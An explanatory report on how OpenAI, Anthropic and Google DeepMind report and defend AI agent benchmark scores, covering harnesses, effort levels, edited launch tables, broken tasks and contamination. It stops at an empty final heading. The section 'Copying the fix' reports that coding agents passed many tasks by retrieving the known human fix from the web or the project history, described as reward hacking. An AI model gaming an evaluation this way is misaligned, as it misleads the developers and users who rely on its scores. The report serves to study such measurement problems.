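# How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind report and defend AI agent benchmark scores

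## What goes into an agent benchmark score?

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools (such as a command line, file editor or web browser) and reacting to the results. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a rule for scoring them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish scores on several of these benchmarks when they release a major model, usually as a table of percentages for tasks such as fixing software and operating a computer.

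The companies present their percentage scores as evidence of progress and use some of them in safety work. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which announced a cleaned-up coding benchmark, describes it as one of several tests for tracking how far the company's models can act on their own. This autonomy is a risk category in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. The companies also concede that the benchmarks have faults, including some broken tasks. Readers need to know what a score measures before they can judge either the claims or the concessions.

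### From answering to acting

An ordinary question-and-answer test has few components. GPQA-Diamond, for instance, consists of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The evaluator pastes a question and its four options into a template, the model replies once, and a short program extracts the chosen letter from the reply. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, ran one model on this test with several prompts and settings, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, chance could explain that spread.

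In an agent test, the model gets an instruction and a live environment, often a container, which works like a small, isolated computer that the evaluator can set up afresh for each task. The model issues a command, the environment runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to choose its next command. Commands can change files, so a wrong edit at step five is still there at step fifty, and mistakes can compound, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

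A model cannot do any of this alone, because it only produces text. The harness, which many sources call a scaffold, is the software that turns that text into actions and gives the model tools, instructions and memory. As Anthropic puts it, anyone who tests an agent is testing the harness and the model together. The environment also affects the score.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page documents one complete set-up. The prompt gives the model a description of the bug, the code, a list of tools and a budget of tokens (the short chunks of text that models read and write). The tools are a command line and two kinds of file editor. The container has no network access, and Epoch AI deletes the part of the project's history that came after the bug report because it contains the human solution. Changes to a set-up like this affect scores, sometimes by a large amount. OpenAI noted in 2024 that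 GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on one set of coding tasks, depending on the harness.

A task is a single problem with a defined starting point and a criterion for success, and a trial is one attempt at it. The grader, which can be a program, a second AI model or a person, decides whether the trial succeeded. A good grader doesn't rely on the agent's own account of its work. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database.

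The score also depends on the effort level, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-5 twice on a set of 276 tasks, at 15.7% with high effort and 14.9% with medium effort, a difference of about two tasks.

### One task from start to finish

The best-known family of agent benchmarks is SWE-bench ("SWE" stands for software engineering). Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the tasks in *SWE-bench* from the public records of 12 Python projects on GitHub, where programmers share code. Users report bugs and request features in posts called issues. A programmer who has a fix submits it as a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve.

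The team collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's tests. (A test is a small program that runs a piece of the code and checks the result.) Then they ran the tests before and after each human fix and threw out every candidate in which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

One of them comes from requests, a widely used Python library for fetching web pages. A user had reported that the library garbled the request method, the word, such as GET, that tells a server what to do. If a program supplied the method as raw bytes, which Python writes as `b'GET'`, one line of the library converted it to text with the `b` and quotation marks included, and the request failed with a "404 Not Found" error.

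*SWE-agent* (2024), the paper behind a harness of the same name, reproduces a full attempt at this task by GPT-4 Turbo. The agent received the text of the issue and the repository (the project's complete code) as it stood before the fix. It searched for the file that the issue mentioned, found two copies, and opened the right one. A second search took it to line 428, where the faulty conversion was. Just above that line it inserted a check, with a comment to explain it:

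```
if isinstance(method, bytes):
    method = method.decode('ascii')
```

In other words, if the method arrives as bytes, it should be properly decoded first. The agent then wrote a short script that sent a request with `b'GET'`, received a success code, deleted the script and submitted its work. The harness saved the change as a patch, a file that lists which lines to add and remove.

The agent's own script counted for nothing in the grading, which starts again from a clean copy. In the procedure that Jimenez and colleagues set out, a program restores the repository to its state before the fix, installs it, adds the tests from the human programmer's pull request, applies the agent's patch and runs those tests. The agent never sees them while it works. They fall into two groups:

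- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in. They check that the bug is gone.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the human fix. They are regression tests, which check that the patch has not broken something that used to work.

The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. A fail-to-pass test can check the exact case described in the issue. In an example from OpenAI, the issue is that a function in a mathematics library crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and the hidden test calls the function on that input and checks the answer.

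Every test in both groups has to pass. There is no partial credit, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one older feature scores zero, the same as an empty patch. In the requests example, the agent's patch passed and the task counted as solved. The human programmer had fixed the bug differently, by calling a helper function already in the library. The two versions behave identically, according to *SWE-agent*, but ignoring the existing helper could make the code harder to maintain, which the score doesn't measure.

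### One attempt or several

A benchmark score is the share of tasks an agent solves. An agent can solve a task in one trial and fail it in the next, so the score also depends on the number of trials and how the evaluator counts the results.

The usual figure is pass@1, the share of tasks solved in a single attempt, often averaged over several trials to smooth out luck. Two other metrics ask different questions. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k trials, and pass^k is the chance that all k trials succeed. If an agent has probability p of solving a task in any one trial, and the trials are independent, then

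pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

Anthropic uses the example of an agent with a 75% chance of success per trial. Its pass@1 is 75%. Its chance of at least one success in three trials is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, and its chance of succeeding in all three is 0.75³, or about 42%. Which number matters depends on how the agent is used. The 98% is relevant to a programmer who can try several patches and keep whichever works, while the 42% is relevant to a company whose agent handles customers' refunds.

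Readers can't calculate pass@3 or pass^3 from a published pass@1 alone, though. The calculation above assumes that every task is equally hard for the agent. If the agent instead always solves three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest, all three scores are 75%, because repeating a task never changes the result. Real agents fall somewhere between these two cases, and only repeated trials on each task can show where.

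### Five benchmarks

In August 2024, OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from the original benchmark. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the original tasks for vague issue descriptions and unfair tests, with three developers checking each task. Most of the 500 tasks are small. The developers judged that 196 would take an experienced programmer less than 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour.

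SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor from Scale AI, with 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. The human solutions average 107 lines of code across four files. Deng and colleagues published 731 of the tasks and kept 858 private as a future check on the public ones. The remaining 276 come from start-ups' private code, and for these they release scores but not the tasks.

Terminal-Bench tests whether an agent can complete tasks on a command line, such as building the core of the Linux operating system from its source code or training a small AI model. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 have 89 tasks each. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the four parts of a task: a written instruction, a container, a set of tests, and a reference solution that proves the task can be done. The tests run inside the container where the agent worked, so they check the state the agent left it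 in, whereas SWE-bench applies the agent's patch to a clean copy of the code.

OSWorld gives the agent a whole desktop computer, which the agent sees through screenshots and controls with the mouse and keyboard. When the agent has finished, scripts check the results, such as files, application settings or database contents.

ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small games without instructions. The agent has to find out by trial and error what its moves do and what counts as winning. Its score depends on how far it gets and how many moves it needs compared with human players.

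### Who runs the test

These scores reach the public in three places. The first is the launch table, which a company publishes on the day it releases a model. The company chooses the benchmarks, harness and effort level, and tests its own model. For rivals' models, it often copies their published scores. It may also have to leave out tasks, usually because they will not run reliably on its machines. Epoch AI records that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and that Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Later Anthropic releases used all 500.

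The second place is the system card, the long technical and safety report that accompanies a model, which Google calls a model card. The company also runs most of these tests itself, but it has room to explain how, and it may add results from outside testers.

Some public leaderboards accept results submitted by an agent's developers. On others, the benchmark's maintainers run every model under the same conditions. Deng and colleagues did this for the first SWE-bench Pro results, running every model in the SWE-agent harness with the same prompt and at most 50 turns. The SWE-bench team likewise runs a comparison in which each model gets a command line and no other tools. Epoch AI, which created neither the models nor the benchmark, publishes its own SWE-bench Verified scores from the 484 tasks that run reliably on its machines.

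Anyone can run a benchmark whose tasks and grading code are public. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on an open 35-billion-parameter model, gives a Terminal-Bench 2.1 score based on one trial of each of the 89 tasks, so each task is worth 1.1 percentage points. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) tests GPT-5.5 on 36 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 as a baseline for an experiment in improving agents. GPT-5.5 solved 21 of them, or 58.33%. Both teams used Terminus 2, the harness that comes with the benchmark.

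## What do the companies disclose with their scores, and what do they leave out?

The launches of early September 2026 make a better case study than later ones because the three companies were scoring many of the same models on the same tests in the same week. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was available by 1 September, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash came out on 2 September and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. All three companies have released stronger models since. In late October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon second on its index of coding agents.

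Each company puts the details behind its scores in a different place. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, has 40 rows of scores for up to six models, with numbered footnotes underneath. Anthropic puts much of the detail in its system cards. Google DeepMind keeps its model cards short. Its *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) refers readers to a separate methodology page. One such page, Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026), covers the benchmarks one by one. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index that runs to 5 November, has no card for Carbon, though only selected users could try the model when it launched in October.

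| | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort level | Best result at any level | Maximum by default | Not stated for Gemini; maximum for rivals where available |
| Trials | Mostly not stated | Average of five by default | Average of five on SWE-bench Pro and OSWorld-Verified |
| Error bars | None | None with the Fable 5.1 launch scores | None |
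| Harness | Own harness on ARC-AGI-3; seldom stated elsewhere | Own set-up; results differ from the public leaderboard on Terminal-Bench Science | Stated for the main coding and computer-use tests |
| Changes to tasks or grading | No time limit on ExploitGym | Modified tasks and grading on OSWorld 2.0; three changes to BenchCAD | None listed |
| Rivals' scores | Leaderboards, rivals' cards, some own runs | Rivals' published figures | Rivals' published figures, leaderboards, some own runs |
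| Missing results | Blank cells, some with a reason | Blocked tasks score zero or go to another model | One long-context test is too long for rivals' models |

### Effort levels and repeated trials

OpenAI's general rule, stated under the table, is to report the highest score at any effort level. Anthropic's default for Fable 5 was to average five trials at maximum effort, according to Digital Applied's (2026) guide to the system card. The two rules can produce different scores because more reasoning doesn't always help. Two days after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the entry for Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. Fable 5 had done best at high effort, not maximum effort.

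Picking the best of several results also tends to inflate a score. Suppose a model is equally good at five effort levels, and each measurement has a standard error of one point. The highest of the five scores will, on average, be about 1.2 points too high. The bias is probably smaller for Astra, because its performance does vary with effort. Artificial Analysis gives Astra 43 at low effort, 52 at medium, 55 at the next two levels and 57 at maximum on one version of its Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests. That spread matters more to users than the bias, because anyone who runs Astra at low effort gets a much weaker agent than the one in the launch table.

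Google reports scores from single attempts, with no voting among parallel answers, and averages "multiple trials" on its smaller benchmarks. The May note doesn't give Gemini's own effort level, though *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation*, from two months earlier, specified high effort.

Readers can't tell from any of this how much chance affects a score. If an agent solves 85% of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 in one run, the standard error is about 3.8 points. Five runs would cut it to 1.7 points if every task were equally hard for the agent, but would leave it at 3.8 if the agent always solved some tasks and always failed the rest. A company with the individual results can calculate the true figure.

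### Special settings

Several of OpenAI's footnotes describe conditions that applied to its own models. On FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, Astra had an extra instruction to avoid needless test files, reuse existing utilities and follow the project's conventions. OpenAI says the text resembles part of the instructions in Codex, its coding product, and that it did not optimise the wording for the test. With the extra instruction, Astra scored 53.3% on the main set, just behind Claude Opus 5 at 53.4% and Fable 5 at 53.5%.

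ExploitGym tests whether agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI removed the benchmark's six-hour time limit for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the change has little effect because both models are fast, but it gives no score with the limit in place.

OpenAI kept a 300-turn limit on another test, which it built from recent flaws in the Chrome browser. Sol scored 5.5%, but OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the limit made this score low, and that Sol reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Astra scored 39.0%, which is about seven times Sol's 5.5% but only about 3.4 times its 11.5%.

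The choice of harness can greatly affect a score. OpenAI discloses that it used its own harness for Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, but leaves out Astra's 62.7% in the benchmark's standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports both scores.

Google ran Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the benchmark's own harness, Terminus 2, so outsiders can repeat that test. For SWE-bench Pro, it used an internal version of its coding product, Antigravity, and outsiders presumably cannot run that version. By default, Google copies the scores that rival companies report for their own models, so a single row of scores can mix several harnesses.

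### One model with two scores

The effect of such choices is easiest to see when two companies report scores for the same model. OpenAI's table for Astra lists Claude Opus 5 at 70.2% on OSWorld 2.0, the newer version of the desktop-computer benchmark. Google's table for Gemini 3.8 Flash, published a day earlier, lists it at 75.4%, according to Vellum's *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*.

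Both figures are partial scores, which give credit for unfinished tasks, but the set-ups differ. OpenAI used a subset of tasks that work without internet access. It took Opus 5's score from the official leaderboard, for which the benchmark's creators ran the Claude models themselves. Google's row is labelled "batch tool enabled", according to Tabbit, a site that summarises the launch documents. The tool presumably lets an agent send several mouse and keyboard actions at once.

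These differences don't affect every model's score by the same amount. Sol scores 65.7% in OpenAI's table and 62.6% in Google's, and Opus 5 leads it by 4.5 points in OpenAI's and 12.8 in Google's. Someone would have to change one setting at a time to find out how much of the change in that lead comes from the tool and how much from the tasks.

Anthropic used a third version of OSWorld 2.0 for the Fable 5.1 system card, with changes to both the tasks and the grading, and OpenAI says in a footnote that it did not use those scores. But OpenAI did print the Claude results, again with a footnote, for BenchCAD, a computer-aided design test that Anthropic changed in three ways. The scores in the BenchCAD row, 95.9% for Astra and 84.3% for Fable 5.1, therefore seem to come from different versions of the test. Anthropic may have had good reason to change the tasks, such as fixing broken ones, but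 the two scores can't be compared closely.

### Refusals and fallback

Safety filters further complicate Anthropic's scores. The company sells Fable 5 with filters that screen requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and the engineering of AI models. When a filter blocks a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, can take over (a "fallback"). Anthropic also has a version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5.

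On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, according to jc-aiwiki, which summarises the system card. Digital Applied reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials hit a refusal and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through, and that Anthropic blames the fallback for the gap. The numbers are at least plausible. If the other trials succeeded at Mythos 5's rate, the fallback trials must have succeeded about 70% of the time:

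0.791 × 88.0% + 0.209 × 70.3% ≈ 84.3%.

An outside test of Fable 5.1 points to almost the same rate. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a score of 85.02% on 267 attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks, 23 of which involved a fallback. Counting those 23 as failures removes 16 successes and lowers the score to 79.03%, so 70% of the fallback attempts had worked. The effect was much larger on SRE Bench, where the filters were triggered on 195 of 262 tasks. Counting those as failures lowers the score from 22.90% to 10.69%, so more than half of the solved tasks had help from a weaker model.

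The higher figure is the useful one for customers, who get the whole system, including the fallback. Neither figure measures what Fable 5.1 could do alone, because the model might have solved some of the blocked tasks itself.

Anthropic also handles blocked tasks differently from one benchmark to another. According to Tabbit's summary of its notes on Fable 5.1, an OSWorld task counts as zero if the safeguards intervene, while Opus models complete restricted tasks in cybersecurity and the life sciences. The same kind of block can therefore lower one score sharply and have little effect on another.

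The two model names add to the confusion. CodingFleet, a review site, credits Fable 5 with Mythos 5's score of 88.0%. OpenAI puts Mythos results in its Fable columns for two tests and says so in a footnote. Anthropic had to change "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections of its system card.

Independent testers had trouble measuring Fable 5. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, most of them used the API, the interface for other programs, where a blocked prompt returned only a refusal unless the tester switched on the fallback. In Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, Opus 4.8 answered blocked prompts automatically, and the software recorded the switch only in a separate log. A tester who didn't search that log would credit Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5. Anthropic also required all users to let it keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days, which is awkward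 for testers who need to keep their questions secret.

### Blank cells and unflattering rows

Companies can also shape a comparison by leaving results out. Dartmouth's *AI Model Benchmark Comparison*, a guide for users of the college's chat service, criticizes providers for choosing which benchmarks to run and what to release. In OpenAI's table, 23 of the 40 rows have no score for Fable 5.1 and 32 have none for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Many of these rows are OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI explains that the Fable models refuse most of the questions in three life-science benchmarks.

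OpenAI's table lists Astra at 67.0 on the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index but leaves Fable 5.1's score blank without explanation. TNW reports that Fable 5.1 leads that index with 70. The result may not have existed when OpenAI compiled the table, but someone reading only the table would not know that Astra trailed by three points.

Still, OpenAI disclosed some losses, including five rows in which a rival beats Astra. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, OpenAI printed 61.2 for Astra, 65.7 for Fable 5.1 and 60.9 for Sol. By this measure Astra had hardly improved on the older Sol, and TNW adds that it cost 75% more per task at maximum effort. In the detailed results, Astra's hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's knowledge test fell to 51% from Sol's 92%, but its results for banking support, scientific programming and long-context reasoning got worse.

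OpenAI also gave the version number of the index, 4.1.1. Readers need it because Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index with harder tasks the day after releasing its Astra results. By the end of September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) listed Astra at 53.

Google's table for Gemini 4 Argon, a model it announced on 30 September, is similarly mixed. *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an audit by the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, counted 19 rows. Argon led outright in 13, tied in one and trailed in five. Google ran Argon itself for ten of the rows. The audit also checked Google's claim to lead the Vals Index, a composite of tests by Vals AI. Argon did lead, but Google's chart left out the model 1.9 points behind it.

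### Edits after launch

The most serious complaint about the September tables is that OpenAI changed its numbers after publishing them. It posted the Astra page shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September, withdrew it, and put it back later that afternoon. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page for *Fortune* and found different figures. OpenAI told her that it could not disclose why it had withdrawn the page, but that the reason had nothing to do with the scores.

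| Score | First copy | Changed to | Later page | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | Helped Astra |
| Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | Helped Sol |
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83%, then 87.8% | Widened Astra's lead |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | Widened Astra's lead |
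| Sol, test on recent Chrome flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% | Narrowed Astra's lead |
| Astra, coding | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% | Helped Astra slightly |
| Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% | Helped Anthropic |
| Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% | Helped Anthropic |

The largest edit lowered Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score, which made Astra look better, as did another edit that halved Astra's hallucination rate. Both were on the page when most people could first open it. The second-largest edit raised Sol's score on the Chrome test, which worked against Astra. OpenAI kept none of these three edits. Of the changes it did keep, one raised an Astra score by 0.2 points and the other two raised Claude scores by 1.5 and 1.9 points. If OpenAI was trying to favor Astra, it reversed most of the advantage, although readers who saw the page on the first afternoon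 may never have seen the corrections.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. It said it had made "fixes" so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the performance users can get. That could explain the small changes, but it is a weaker explanation for Fable 5.1's fall of almost ten points on FrontierMath, a mathematics test. The scores in that row are consistent with a set of 41 problems, so the drop would be four problems. If OpenAI had copied the score from a leaderboard, as Forlini says companies usually do for rivals' models, noise in its own runs could not have changed it.

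OpenAI also changed its explanation of Sol's score on the Chrome test. It told Forlini that the 11.5% reflected a reasoning level that customers could not buy. In the later footnote, it instead attributed the 5.5% to the turn limit and noted that customers would not face that limit.

Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy see a possibility of "benchmaxxing", or re-running a test under different conditions to get a higher score. They told Forlini that a company can do this quickly and that it helps with marketing. The archived copies can't establish that OpenAI did so, because a correction and a favourable re-run would look the same from outside. Reuel and Hardy's criticism of the documentation is better supported. For the internal hallucination test, they found "barely any details about the evaluation" in Astra's system card, not even the number of test items. Without that number,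 nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether noise could have halved the rate.

Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was less suspicious. He told Forlini that the model version, harness and grading often keep changing until the last days before a launch, so late edits didn't surprise him. He would like companies to routinely report what changed in the test when they revise a score.

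OpenAI and Anthropic already do something close to this in their system cards. Anthropic lists its corrections to the Fable 5 card in a dated changelog. OpenAI (2026) recorded in Astra's card on 22 September that it had updated some of the alignment tests, and it added the new results in an appendix. The launch page has no such log, so Forlini had to reconstruct the changes from archived copies.

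## Why do the companies keep using benchmarks they know to be flawed?

A benchmark score will be misleading if many of the tasks are broken, even if the company runs the benchmark carefully and discloses every setting. OpenAI has published detailed evidence of this in audits of two coding benchmarks it had recommended.

### Two audits and a retraction

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task set it helped create in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: faulty tests and contamination, which is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data.

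For the audit, OpenAI took 138 tasks that o3, one of its older models, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. The reviewers found material faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests accepted only one implementation, which the task description did not specify. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The other seven had assorted problems.

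The task pylint-4551 shows how a good fix can fail. A user wanted pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes, to read Python's type hints, so that a parameter declared as `a: str = None` would appear as `a : String`. The human programmer's fix happened to include a new function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, but the hidden tests import the function from a specific file. If an agent writes equivalent code under another name, the import fails and the task counts as unsolved.

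To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to draw out details. It had been given the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce parts of the description or the human fix for some tasks. Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, and Gemini recalled both changed lines of a fix when given little more than the task's ID. The test shows that there was contamination but not how much, because OpenAI didn't publish a count of such tasks for each model.

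OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a stopgap. It had found some contamination there too, but less, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. OpenAI then audited Pro's 731 public tasks and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to 8 July.

This time an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined each one in its own environment, where they could run the tests and study failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 and judged 249 broken. In one broken task, the description called for a single space but the hidden test required two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI estimated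 that about 30% of Pro was broken and withdrew its recommendation four and a half months after making it, without naming a replacement.

### Scores above the ceiling

If broken tasks were impossible to pass, no agent could score higher than the percentage of tasks that aren't broken. In June 2026, between the two audits, Anthropic published results well above that limit.

| | Verified | Pro, agent-led review | Pro, engineers' review |
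|---|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 82 of 500 (16.4%) | 200 of 731 (27.4%) | 249 of 731 (34.1%) |
| Score for passing every other task | 83.6% | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Anthropic's reported score | 95% (Fable 5) | 80.3% (Mythos 5) | 80.3% (Mythos 5) |
| Least that broken tasks contributed | 11.4 points | 7.7 points | 14.4 points |

On Verified, Fable 5 must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty tasks, and that assumes it passed everything else.

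Contamination is one likely reason. OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One task required a parameter named `edit_only` that wasn't in its description. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the parameter and roughly when Django, a web framework, had introduced it. Such knowledge is also useful to working programmers, but it won't help an agent build a feature that nobody has written yet.

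In the April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports testing how much memorization affected the scores. A Claude model compared every patch with the human fix and estimated the probability that the agent had memorized it, and a second check looked for copied comments. If either check flagged any model's attempt at a task, Anthropic removed that task for all models and recalculated the scores. At the main setting, this removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark. Mythos Preview kept most of its lead over Claude Opus 4.6, which was originally 13.1 points on Verified and 24.4 on Pro and shrank by at most 3.5 points.

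Anthropic found some signs of memorization but concluded that it did not explain the improvement. That conclusion seems right for the gap between those two models. The check is less informative about how inflated each model's score is, because an agent that remembers only a required name could write the rest of the patch differently and go undetected. For Fable 5, Anthropic refers readers to the April check instead of reporting a new one.

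Lax tests explain part of the excess on Pro. Some of its "broken" tasks are too easy because their tests barely check the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. The agent-led review put 4.1% of the benchmark in this group, and the engineers chose lax tests as the most common fault for 9.4%. Even if Mythos 5 passed all of these tasks, roughly 4 to 5 points of its score must have come from tasks with unfair tests or bad instructions. Lax tests don't explain the excess on Verified well, since OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had trouble passing.

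An agent can also guess an unstated requirement, perhaps from the style of the surrounding code. OpenAI concedes that some models might come up with `get_annotation` on their own. It seems less likely that Fable 5 guessed correctly on most of the 82 tasks without help from memory.

Perhaps the auditors were also too severe and counted some difficult but fair tasks as flawed. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) estimated a much lower error rate. They inspected 40 tasks that none of the top five leaderboard entries had solved, found 14 invalid, and estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was faulty. But even a 5% error rate would limit scores to 95%, and Fable 5 would have had to pass every valid task to reach that limit. An overly severe audit might therefore explain much of the excess, but probably not all of it. Nobody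 outside the companies has the task-by-task results needed to determine how much each cause contributed.

### Copying the fix

An agent with web access can look up an answer it doesn't remember. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how the coding-software company Cursor checked for this in 731 attempts at Pro tasks by Claude Opus 4.8. An AI auditor read each attempt without knowing whether it had passed. In 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the known fix. Usually it had found the merged pull request or the corrected file online. In other cases it had searched the project's history, because Cursor's copies still contained the fix.

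Cursor then removed the history, blocked almost all network access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor sells a competing model, Composer 2.5, so it has an interest in making Claude look worse, but Composer fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. On a multilingual version of SWE-bench, GPT-5.5 lost 3.4 points at its highest tested effort level, compared with 9.1 for Opus 4.8.

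Copying raised the score less than the 63% figure suggests. That figure corresponds to about 400 tasks, while the drop in the score corresponds to about 100. If all the lost tasks were ones where Opus 4.8 had copied the fix, it could solve roughly three quarters of the copied tasks without looking at the fix.

The study also doesn't establish that copying inflated Anthropic's own figure. Anthropic reported 69.2% for Opus 4.8 on Pro, which is lower than Cursor's result when the answers were inaccessible. The two companies used different set-ups, and Jain notes that the amount of copying depends on the prompt. Agents tried to copy more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

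### The case for using them anyway

Anthropic says it does not take a score at face value until someone has studied the test and read some transcripts, the full records of what the agent did. When a leading model fails a task every time over many trials, the company usually suspects a flaw in the task.

A flawed benchmark can understate an agent's ability as well as overstate it. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some results involved randomness, so nobody could reproduce them exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Anthropic made both changes before reporting the new score, so it's unclear how much of the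 gain came from the repairs.

None of the three companies seems to have published a complete defence of flawed benchmarks. OpenAI and Anthropic have each supplied parts of one.

OpenAI's part is that a benchmark can be useful for a while. It still holds that Verified gave a strong signal of progress after its release, and that the test became unsuitable only at the performance levels of 2026. A little algebra shows why this is plausible. Suppose that a share b of the tasks is impossible for everyone, and that an agent passes a share s of the others. Then

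score = (1 − b) × s.

If 16.4% of the tasks are broken, an agent that passes half of the sound tasks scores 41.8%, and one that passes three quarters scores 62.7%. Both scores are too low, but the better agent still ranks higher. The ranking becomes less reliable when agents pass nearly all the sound tasks, because the broken tasks then begin to decide the order. This is close to what Anthropic calls saturation, when agents have passed all the solvable tasks and the benchmark can no longer be used to measure improvement. Anthropic warns that even before that point, a large gain in ability may raise the score only slightly.

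Pro's record supports OpenAI's argument better than the retraction might suggest. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By the engineers' count, 249 of those tasks were broken. Even if the early model passed none of the broken tasks and the later one passed them all, the share of sound tasks solved would still have risen from 35% to 70%. Broken tasks therefore can't account for the whole rise, although contamination, copied fixes and better harnesses may have contributed to the rest.

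Both companies also argue that people can find and fix the faults, as the maintainers of Terminal-Bench did for version 2.1. OpenAI adds that AI makes this easier because agents can inspect tests and failed attempts on a scale that used to be impractical. Its agents were useful in the Pro audit, but they found fewer broken tasks than the engineers did and often missed a second fault in the same task.

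Anthropic also argues that benchmarks are one source of evidence among several. It compares its methods to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, because monitoring of real use, user feedback and human review can catch problems that the automated tests miss.

Finally, safety decisions need some measure of what a model can do. OpenAI makes this point about its Preparedness Framework. It was already arguing in 2024 that it must examine the tests themselves, because a bad test can overstate or understate a risk.

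Google DeepMind appears to have made no comparable public statement. It has reported SWE-bench Pro scores, so it presumably finds them informative, but reporting them doesn't show its reasons or mean that it accepts the other companies' arguments.

Commercial interest can't be the only reason to keep a flawed test. Epoch AI, which has no model to sell, now labels Verified "Flawed" and still runs it. Anthropic does sometimes drop a test. It left MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with images, out of the Mythos Preview card because it found many of the images in its training data and had no good way to estimate the effect.

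### Problems with the defence

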